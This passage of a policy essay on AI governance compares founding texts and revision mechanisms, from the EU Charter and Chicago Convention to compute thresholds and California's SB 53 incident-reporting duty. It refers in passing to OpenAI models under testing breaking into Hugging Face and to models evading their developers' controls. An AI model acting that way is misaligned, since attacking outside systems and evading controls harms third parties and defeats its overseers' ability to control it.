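The result on flexibility suggests that making AI rules very hard to change may not protect them. Entrenchment stops small changes, and the pressure for them may build until somebody abandons the whole text. The rate of 3.6 percent a year is not a forecast for an AI charter, which would be less exposed to coups than a national constitution but more exposed to changes in the technology.

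### Data protection and the AI Act

EU institutions regulate personal data under a founding text, but they have none for AI. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data. It requires fair processing for specified purposes and an independent authority to check compliance, and it lets people see and correct the data others hold about them. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires Parliament and the Council to make the detailed rules. They passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) under that article in 2016.

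Judges have often used the Charter. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everybody's communications, because it interfered too much with privacy and data protection. In 2015 and 2020 it struck down two successive arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. These rulings were unpopular, especially in Washington, but the judges could cite a provision on personal data that every member state had accepted.

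The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the same treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works. Article 16 supports the Act's limits on some police uses of biometric identification. The reliance on Article 114 partly explains why the Act treats AI so much like a product. Article 114 also limits what the EU may do. In 2000 the court annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to help the market, regardless of its effect on health. The AI Act is probably safe from that objection, since it prevents 27 countries from writing different laws, but its defenders would have to argue about trade even though the main concern is safety.

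The Charter also applies to AI through its articles on dignity, privacy and discrimination. In December 2023 the court in effect made an AI rule from data protection law when it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. But no article of the Charter deals with frontier models, so if Parliament and the Council repealed the duties of frontier developers, an opponent would struggle to say which right the repeal had breached. Article 8 would survive a repeal of the GDPR, and the court could test whatever law was left against it.

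Data protection might be fairly secure in Europe even without Article 8. The EU's first data protection directive, in 1995, rested on the internal-market power, just as the AI Act does. When the Charter became binding in December 2009, Europeans had already lived with ordinary data protection legislation for 14 years, so the Charter partly recorded an existing agreement. Article 8 also did not stop the Commission from proposing to loosen parts of the GDPR alongside the Omnibus.

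Some European politicians want AI to follow the same path. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution proposing new Charter rights, including "algorithmic transparency" and protection of a person's likeness (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* describes the resolution as non-binding. In practice, all 27 member states would have to agree to change the Charter.

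### Civil aviation

Aviation is an example of a technology with a founding text. In December 1944, after five weeks of negotiation in Chicago, 52 countries signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation. It took effect in 1947 and now has 193 parties. The convention recognises each country's sovereignty over its own airspace and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council of elected member states adopts technical standards.

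The council needs a two-thirds vote to adopt a standard in one of the convention's annexes. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of countries object. A country that cannot comply may notify ICAO that its own rules differ. The convention is much harder to amend. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the members agreed within a year to add an article against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The article did not take effect until 1998, and the standards changed many times in those 15 years.

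Accident reporting is the nearest equivalent to the 15-day duty. The convention requires a country to hold an inquiry into certain serious accidents to foreign aircraft on its territory. An annex supplies the details, such as a 30-day deadline for a preliminary report, and states that the purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Regulators can change the deadline without renegotiating who investigates.

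A treaty can settle which level of government has authority over a subject within a country. Canada's constitution of 1867 divided powers between the national and provincial governments but did not mention aircraft. In the early 1930s, Canada's highest court of appeal, which then sat in London, ruled that the national government had authority over aviation, largely because that government had to carry out an international convention on flying. An AI treaty might similarly affect the debate in a federal country over which level of government should regulate developers.

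The comparison with aviation has limits. Governments had a strong reason to agree on aviation rules because an airline needs a country's permission to land there, whereas a developer can offer a model abroad over the internet without asking anyone. Aviation also succeeded on the second attempt. The United States never ratified the first convention, signed in Paris in 1919, and the Chicago Convention replaced it about 25 years later.

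### Ordinary statutes that become foundations

A country can also get something like a founding text through ordinary legislation. In 2001 the law professor William Eskridge and the political scientist John Ferejohn called a law a "super-statute" if it sets up a new framework for policy, sticks in public culture, and comes to influence the law well beyond its own wording. Their examples include the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress could repeal either by the ordinary procedure, but there is no serious campaign to do so. Lawmakers, agencies and judges treat the basic principle of each as settled and argue about how to apply it.

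Super-statutes appeal to people who care about equal votes, because later majorities can still change them. They also suggest how legitimacy might produce durability. The Civil Rights Act, for example, passed after one of the longest debates in Senate history and faced determined resistance, but many of its opponents came to support it and later Congresses extended it.

The idea of a super-statute is close to circular. A law gets the label only after it has lasted, so the label cannot explain why it lasted. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify likely super-statutes soon after enactment and see whether they outlast other laws.

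Among AI laws, the EU's AI Act most clearly sets up a new framework, but legislators have already postponed a large part of it. SB 53 is more modest, though later bills have repeated much of its approach to incident reporting, a small sign of influence beyond what it requires. A federal law would have a better chance of becoming a super-statute, because Congress could displace SB 53 however well established it became in California.

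### The Council of Europe's convention

The best candidate for an international founding text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Five signatories, including at least three Council member states, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

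The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, in late October 2026 (Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three Council members still have to ratify, along with one more signatory, whether or not it is a member. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if all four ratified in December 2026, it would not be in force before April 2027.

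Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law but, for now, governments mainly use it to express support for human rights. Signing improves their reputation, and they can put off the domestic work that ratification requires. Signing has some legal effect, since a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose.

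Under the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024), governments should ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty contains principles on dignity, transparency, accountability and reliability, and requires each country to have an independent body to oversee compliance. It does not create an international rule-maker like ICAO's council. A conference of the parties could recommend interpretations, but no court has automatic power to decide disputes. Countries would settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on.

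The treaty's coverage of frontier AI is thin. It excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, each country may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* calls this a "get-out clause", and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI was testing unreleased models when they broke into Hugging Face, so lawyers could dispute whether the treaty would have applied.

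The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. A founding text usually comes before the statutes it shapes, but here the AI Act came first and gives the treaty most of its practical content in Europe, so the treaty can do little to guide the Act. The treaty might still make the Act harder to repeal, because the EU would then need another way to apply the treaty to companies.

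An amendment to the treaty takes effect only when every party has accepted it, but any party can leave with between three and four months' notice. Evidence on national constitutions suggests that this is a poor design for durability, since a dissatisfied government would find it much easier to leave than to get the text corrected. The parties could add some flexibility by making further agreements on particular problems.

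The table compares these texts on the five functions.

| Function | EU data protection | Civil aviation | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorises a rule-maker | Parliament and the Council | ICAO's council | Relies mainly on the market power | Leaves this to each country |
| Divides powers | Separates supervision from politics | Between ICAO and its members | By ordinary legislation | Very little |
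| Gives interpreters words | A right to data protection | Detailed articles and annexes | The Act itself and general Charter rights | Broad principles |
| Entrenches basic choices | Strongly | Fairly strongly | No more than other EU legislation | Hard to amend, easy to leave |
| Gives opponents a common reference | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not yet in force |

### A company's "constitution"

Anthropic trains its model Claude using a long document, which it calls a "constitution", about the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. It published a new version in January 2026. The document resembles a founding text in some ways, since it gives the people who train Claude words to be faithful to and ranks instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and individual users.

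Anthropic calls its document on how a model should behave a constitution, but the document doesn't establish who may make rules for people, as a founding text does. It gives nobody authority over another developer or the public. The company wrote it and can rewrite it, as it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a citizen who thinks a passage is wrong cannot vote on it or challenge it in court. Anthropic has said that it chose the word "constitution" for lack of a perfect one. President Trump's comparison of the White House Accord to a constitution is even less apt, because nobody can enforce the accord.

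### Whether AI should have one

The American dispute over preemption shows how hard it would be for a founding text to settle who decides, as its supporters hope it would. The Constitution fairly clearly allows Congress to displace state laws on interstate commerce, but the two sides disagree about whether it should. A text could settle this only by taking the choice away from Congress, for example by guaranteeing states the right to set stricter safety rules. That would require a constitutional amendment, and the people who now disagree about a bill would disagree about the amendment too, with more at stake.

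An international text would offer more, because negotiating a treaty would give people abroad a voice through their own governments, as Christiano recommends. Every member of the International Civil Aviation Organization has one vote in its assembly. In its November 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for an international agreement on AI modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. A committee had scheduled a discussion of a possible International Convention on AI for April 2026, according to the Parliament's announcement *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

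The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows how rules can protect the countries that are ahead when the rules are written. It took effect in 1970 and recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India has refused to join, objecting that the treaty divides the world permanently into two classes. An AI treaty that let today's leading countries keep their most capable models and restricted everyone else would invite the same complaint. Such a treaty might also protect the leading developers if they supplied most of the technical advice.

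Drafters can also get things wrong. Americans put a ban on alcohol into their Constitution in 1919 and needed another amendment to remove it in 1933. The Chicago Convention exempts fuel on board an arriving aircraft from customs duties, and many later agreements between countries extended the exemption to fuel they supply. These exemptions suited a young industry but now make it harder to tax aviation's emissions. If Europeans had based a founding text for AI on the Commission's 2021 proposal, it would have included no obligations for general-purpose models.

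A short text on procedure would age better than one containing thresholds or lists of dangerous abilities. But much of the power lies in the procedure. A rule that two-thirds of countries must approve any new safety standard would favour those who want few standards, even if it looked neutral. The equal-votes objection to entrenching a rule also applies to entrenching a procedure.

Experience makes parts of a founding text easier to write. The Chicago Convention came 41 years after the first powered flight, and Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding 14 years after Europe's first directive on data protection. The drafters of both knew which rules had worked and where the main disagreements lay. The first duties on frontier AI developers are less than two years old, so anyone drafting a text now would have to guess at much of this. But if drafting waits, the leading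 companies and countries may extend their lead and gain more influence over the text.

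## How bodies can share the work of making and revising a rule

In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Congress expected every household to own a digital tape recorder, and the act's definition of a covered recording left out those stored on computer hard drives. An early MP3 player, the Rio, copied songs only from hard drives, so a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not cover it, while admitting that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". The act is still in force and would count as a success if judged only by how long it has lasted.

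*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the act to illustrate a common fault in technology law. Lawmakers often cannot measure what worries them, so they regulate something easier to identify. The technology then changes until the substitute no longer matches the original concern. In frontier AI laws, legislators use the number of computing operations in a training run as a substitute for dangerous abilities.

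### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both start at 10^26 operations. The figure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But better training methods and better data keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then a capability that needed 10^26 operations at enactment needs this much after t years:

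C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

| Yearly improvement (g) | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, then by September 2027 a developer could match the weakest model the law originally covered with a ninth of the compute, and would not have to report incidents to California. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the developer would need one thirty-sixth of the compute, which is also well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

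A factor of three is close to the older estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates an estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined results from many tests into one capability score. Its central estimate is that progress from sources other than added compute raises frontier scores each year by as much as a sixfold increase in compute would. Among Llama models that shared a training recipe, the score rose by about 0.168 whenever the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Frontier scores rose by 0.297 a year for reasons other than compute, so the yearly improvement is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. The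 estimate depends heavily on which Llama models are used, and the plausible range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and says the guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold from the same data, depending on the averaging method.

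A single rate also does not capture differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a rate measured on small models may not hold near 10^26.

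### Whether the number should rise or fall

These estimates suggest lowering the threshold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for doing so. But the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so more and more models cross any fixed threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Many of them will be unremarkable by then, which is an argument for raising the threshold.

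Whether a law's threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant for the few most capable models of the day, the threshold should rise with them. If it is meant for any model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall as such models become cheaper to train. An official whose job is to "update" the threshold has to choose between these purposes, which is a political choice even if it looks like arithmetic. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its threshold but not lower it, so its sponsors have in effect already chosen the first purpose.

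A body that can change only the number in a rule cannot fix the rule when the measure itself fails. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the limit six times as ordinary machines improved, and it reached 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines would have worked, yet the government kept the measure until 2006. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute thresholds for AI will fail in a similar way if a dangerous model ever needs no more than a single consumer graphics chip.

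### Durable authority and durable content

The rule about who may set a threshold, and how, can last much longer than the threshold, so a rule can have durable authority without durable content. California's legislature wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the Department of Technology may only send the legislature yearly recommendations about the definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. By contrast, amendments to SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let a state office update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis.

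The EU AI Act goes further and requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi found in April that it had not committed to a change, despite calls for one from experts and governments. Until the Commission uses this power, developers face the same fixed threshold as they would if the Commission could not amend it.

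Some parts of a rule should last. A developer that builds a system for detecting incidents needs to know that the duty to report them will still exist in five years. It has much less reason to rely on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, because its next model will use a different amount of compute. Legislators can therefore make the duty hard to remove and the threshold easy to change.

### Tools for revision, and how they fail

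The most direct tool is a statute that states a goal and lets an agency set the threshold. This fails if the goal is so vague that the agency decides how much risk the public should bear. The legislature can prevent this by stating what the threshold stands for, such as a model's ability to give expert help with a biological weapon. Given recent Supreme Court decisions, Congress would also be wise to grant the agency this power expressly. A clause explaining the law's purpose can help judges with cases like the Rio, though the Institute for Law & AI concedes there is little evidence on how well such clauses work.

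A scheduled review is easier to enact because it commits nobody to a change, which is also its weakness. American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, according to the Institute, although some other countries do better. Reviewers would find it harder to report no problems if they had to list every known incident that the current definition missed. Even then, California's legislators could ignore the Department of Technology's advice.

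Sunset clauses force a decision, but they also change who benefits from deadlock. Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can normally protect a law from repeal. If the law has a sunset clause, 41 senators can also end it by blocking its renewal. Sometimes a single senator can do so, as happened in July 2023 with a federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme shortly before it expired, but one senator objected to a quick vote and it lapsed. Congress had still not restored it two years later.

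The FRONTIER Act would put time limits on its suspension orders, but in a reporting law the threshold is the safest part to limit in this way. The duty to report would continue indefinitely, and a fallback in the statute would apply if the agency had not confirmed or replaced the threshold by a set date.

Suppose the fallback divides the threshold by three every year. After four years, the threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24. If the true rate of improvement was tenfold a year, that is still more than 100 times too high to cover models with the original capability. If the true rate was twofold, it is about five times too low and covers models weaker than anyone intended. The fallback is a crude substitute for a decision, but it would give both the agency and the developers a reason to want a better threshold.

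Outsiders can also start a revision if the agency has to answer their petitions with reasons that a court can check. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003. In 2007, seven and a half years after the petition, the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the agency's reasons had little to do with the statute and that it had to decide again. With a threefold improvement each year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall almost 4,000-fold in that time. A petition right for AI rules would need a deadline for the agency's answer, perhaps two months, after which the petitioner could go to court.

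### Abiri's three principles

Abiri offers three principles for making AI rules that people recognise as rightful. He calls them integration, familiarity and contestation.

Integration means making the rules through institutions that a political community already accepts as entitled to make them, such as a legislature or a regulator. Abiri adds regular amendment cycles and petitions that officials must answer. But Americans who accept both Congress and their state legislature can still disagree about which should regulate AI.

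Familiarity means publishing rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use, with plain language, stable categories and a public record of changes. Frequent revision makes familiarity harder to achieve, because people cannot easily learn a rule that keeps changing. Abiri suggests guides that show how old categories correspond to new ones. Revising only the technical parts would also help, because few people outside the companies need to learn them.

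Contestation means that people can challenge a decision, get an impartial review on a published timetable and receive a remedy. This suits someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected. A reporting duty produces no decision about a member of the public, so it is less clear who would bring the challenge.

Evidence that Abiri himself cites supports a broader objection. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) found that the outward forms of law made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of online censorship. A government could therefore follow the visible parts of Abiri's programme and win acceptance for a rule it had no right to make. Abiri warns against empty ceremony and wants real public authorship behind the forms. But he defines legitimacy as recognition, so he needs a separate moral argument to explain what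 is wrong with a ceremony that convinces people.

### Registration before regulation

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that lawmakers have focused too much on what AI developers must do and too little on how governments gather information and make decisions. Her main example is a national register of frontier models, which she proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Before selling access to such a model, a developer would confidentially tell the government its size, its training data, how it was tested and what risks the developer knows of. The model would not have to pass any test. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would also face penalties, much as employers do for hiring people without the right to work.

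Hadfield's threshold would be based on what the government doesn't know about AI models, rather than on how dangerous they are. This avoids much of the argument about danger, because people on both sides can still agree that officials should know which models exist. It also gives later rule-makers some evidence to work with.

The register is not entirely neutral, however. Hadfield points out that officials could suspend a model's registration, which would work as an "off-switch" because customers would have to stop using it. If the law covers only process, the official in charge of the register has to decide how much risk justifies suspension. Registration at the point of sale would also not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still testing them. A legislature could fix both problems by requiring registration before training and writing the grounds for suspension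 into the statute, but it would then be making the substantive choices that registration was supposed to postpone.

### A share of the decision for the public

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everybody should have a part in governing AI because it will affect everybody. Unlike consultation, co-governance gives members of the public part of the power to decide, lets them help set the agenda, and has them meet over months or years. The chapter's best example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where more than 14,000 residents a year met to decide how to spend over a tenth of the city's budget. Corruption fell and more people took part in local government.

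About 99 percent of Porto Alegre's 1.3 million residents did not attend its participatory budgeting meetings. They had to live with decisions that other residents made, so Lafont's objection to mini-publics applies to them. Attendees knew things that officials did not, such as which streets flooded, but few residents have comparable knowledge of how an AI model evades its developer's controls. The arrangement was not especially durable either. It weakened after the party that created it lost the city government in 2004, and a later mayor suspended it in 2017.

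The chapter does not offer a detailed design for co-governance of AI. It presents a federal consultation that drew 332 comments as an early step, but the commenters had no share in the decision, so the consultation was not co-governance by the chapter's definition. Co-governance seems more promising for questions of value. A standing panel of citizens could say which harms they most want to hear about, and officials could be required to put them on the agenda for the next revision.

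### The 15-day duty as a shared rule

The legislature set nearly every part of SB 53's reporting duty itself. The table shows one way to divide the work on the same rule among several bodies.

| Decision | SB 53 | Shared version | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether developers must report | Legislature | Legislature, with no expiry date | Congress preempts the duty |
| Which developers must report | Legislature, at 10^26 | Agency, for a purpose the legislature states; a fallback applies if it does nothing | The agency picks a number that suits the industry |
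| What counts as an incident | Legislature, in four categories | Legislature sets a minimum list; agency adds to it on expert advice | The list grows until nobody reads the reports |
| The deadline | Legislature, at 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Legislature sets 15 days as the maximum; agency may shorten it for particular harms | Developers file hurried, empty reports |
| Disputes | Attorney general sues; a court decides | Developer reports first, then appeals to an independent hearing officer and a court | Appeals take too long |
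| Requests for change | Anyone may lobby the legislature | Anyone may petition the agency, which must answer in 60 days | Companies or campaigners flood the agency |

The two versions would treat the Hugging Face attack differently, because it arguably fell outside SB 53's definition. In the shared version, OpenAI would file a confidential report within 15 days and argue about the definition afterwards. Filing a report that turns out not to be required does a developer little harm, but officials may not learn of a danger if the developer doesn't report it.

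The gap in the definition would also close sooner if an agency had the power to add categories. Such an agency could have adopted a temporary category within weeks of the attack, then taken comments on a permanent version. Instead, in September 2026 Newsom could only ask for recommendations, which the legislature will not take up until 2027. A statute passed then will normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to speed it up.

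An agency that did all the work listed in the table could move just as fast, but it would judge appeals against its own decisions, and a new governor's appointees could strip the rule of its substance without a vote in the legislature. A freestanding expert committee would have no right to impose the rule, and a judge's ruling would bind only the company in the case. When the bodies share the work, experts and judges still influence the rule, but the legislature has authorised them to do so and can take that power back.

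Sharing the work also has drawbacks. Developers with permanent lobbyists could lobby an agency, a committee and a hearing officer as well as a legislature, and each body could blame another for a bad rule. Secrecy would also weaken the petition right, because outsiders cannot easily ask for a new category if they never hear about the incidents that fall outside the existing ones. SB 53 helps a little. According to a California Legislature analysis, members of the public can report incidents, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names. The summary covers only incidents that meet the definition, so it would need a section on near misses.

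All this may be too elaborate for a duty that applies to a handful of companies. California could get most of the benefit from two amendments to SB 53. One would let the Office of Emergency Services add categories of incident for a year at a time, and the other would give the 10^26 threshold an expiry date and a fallback.
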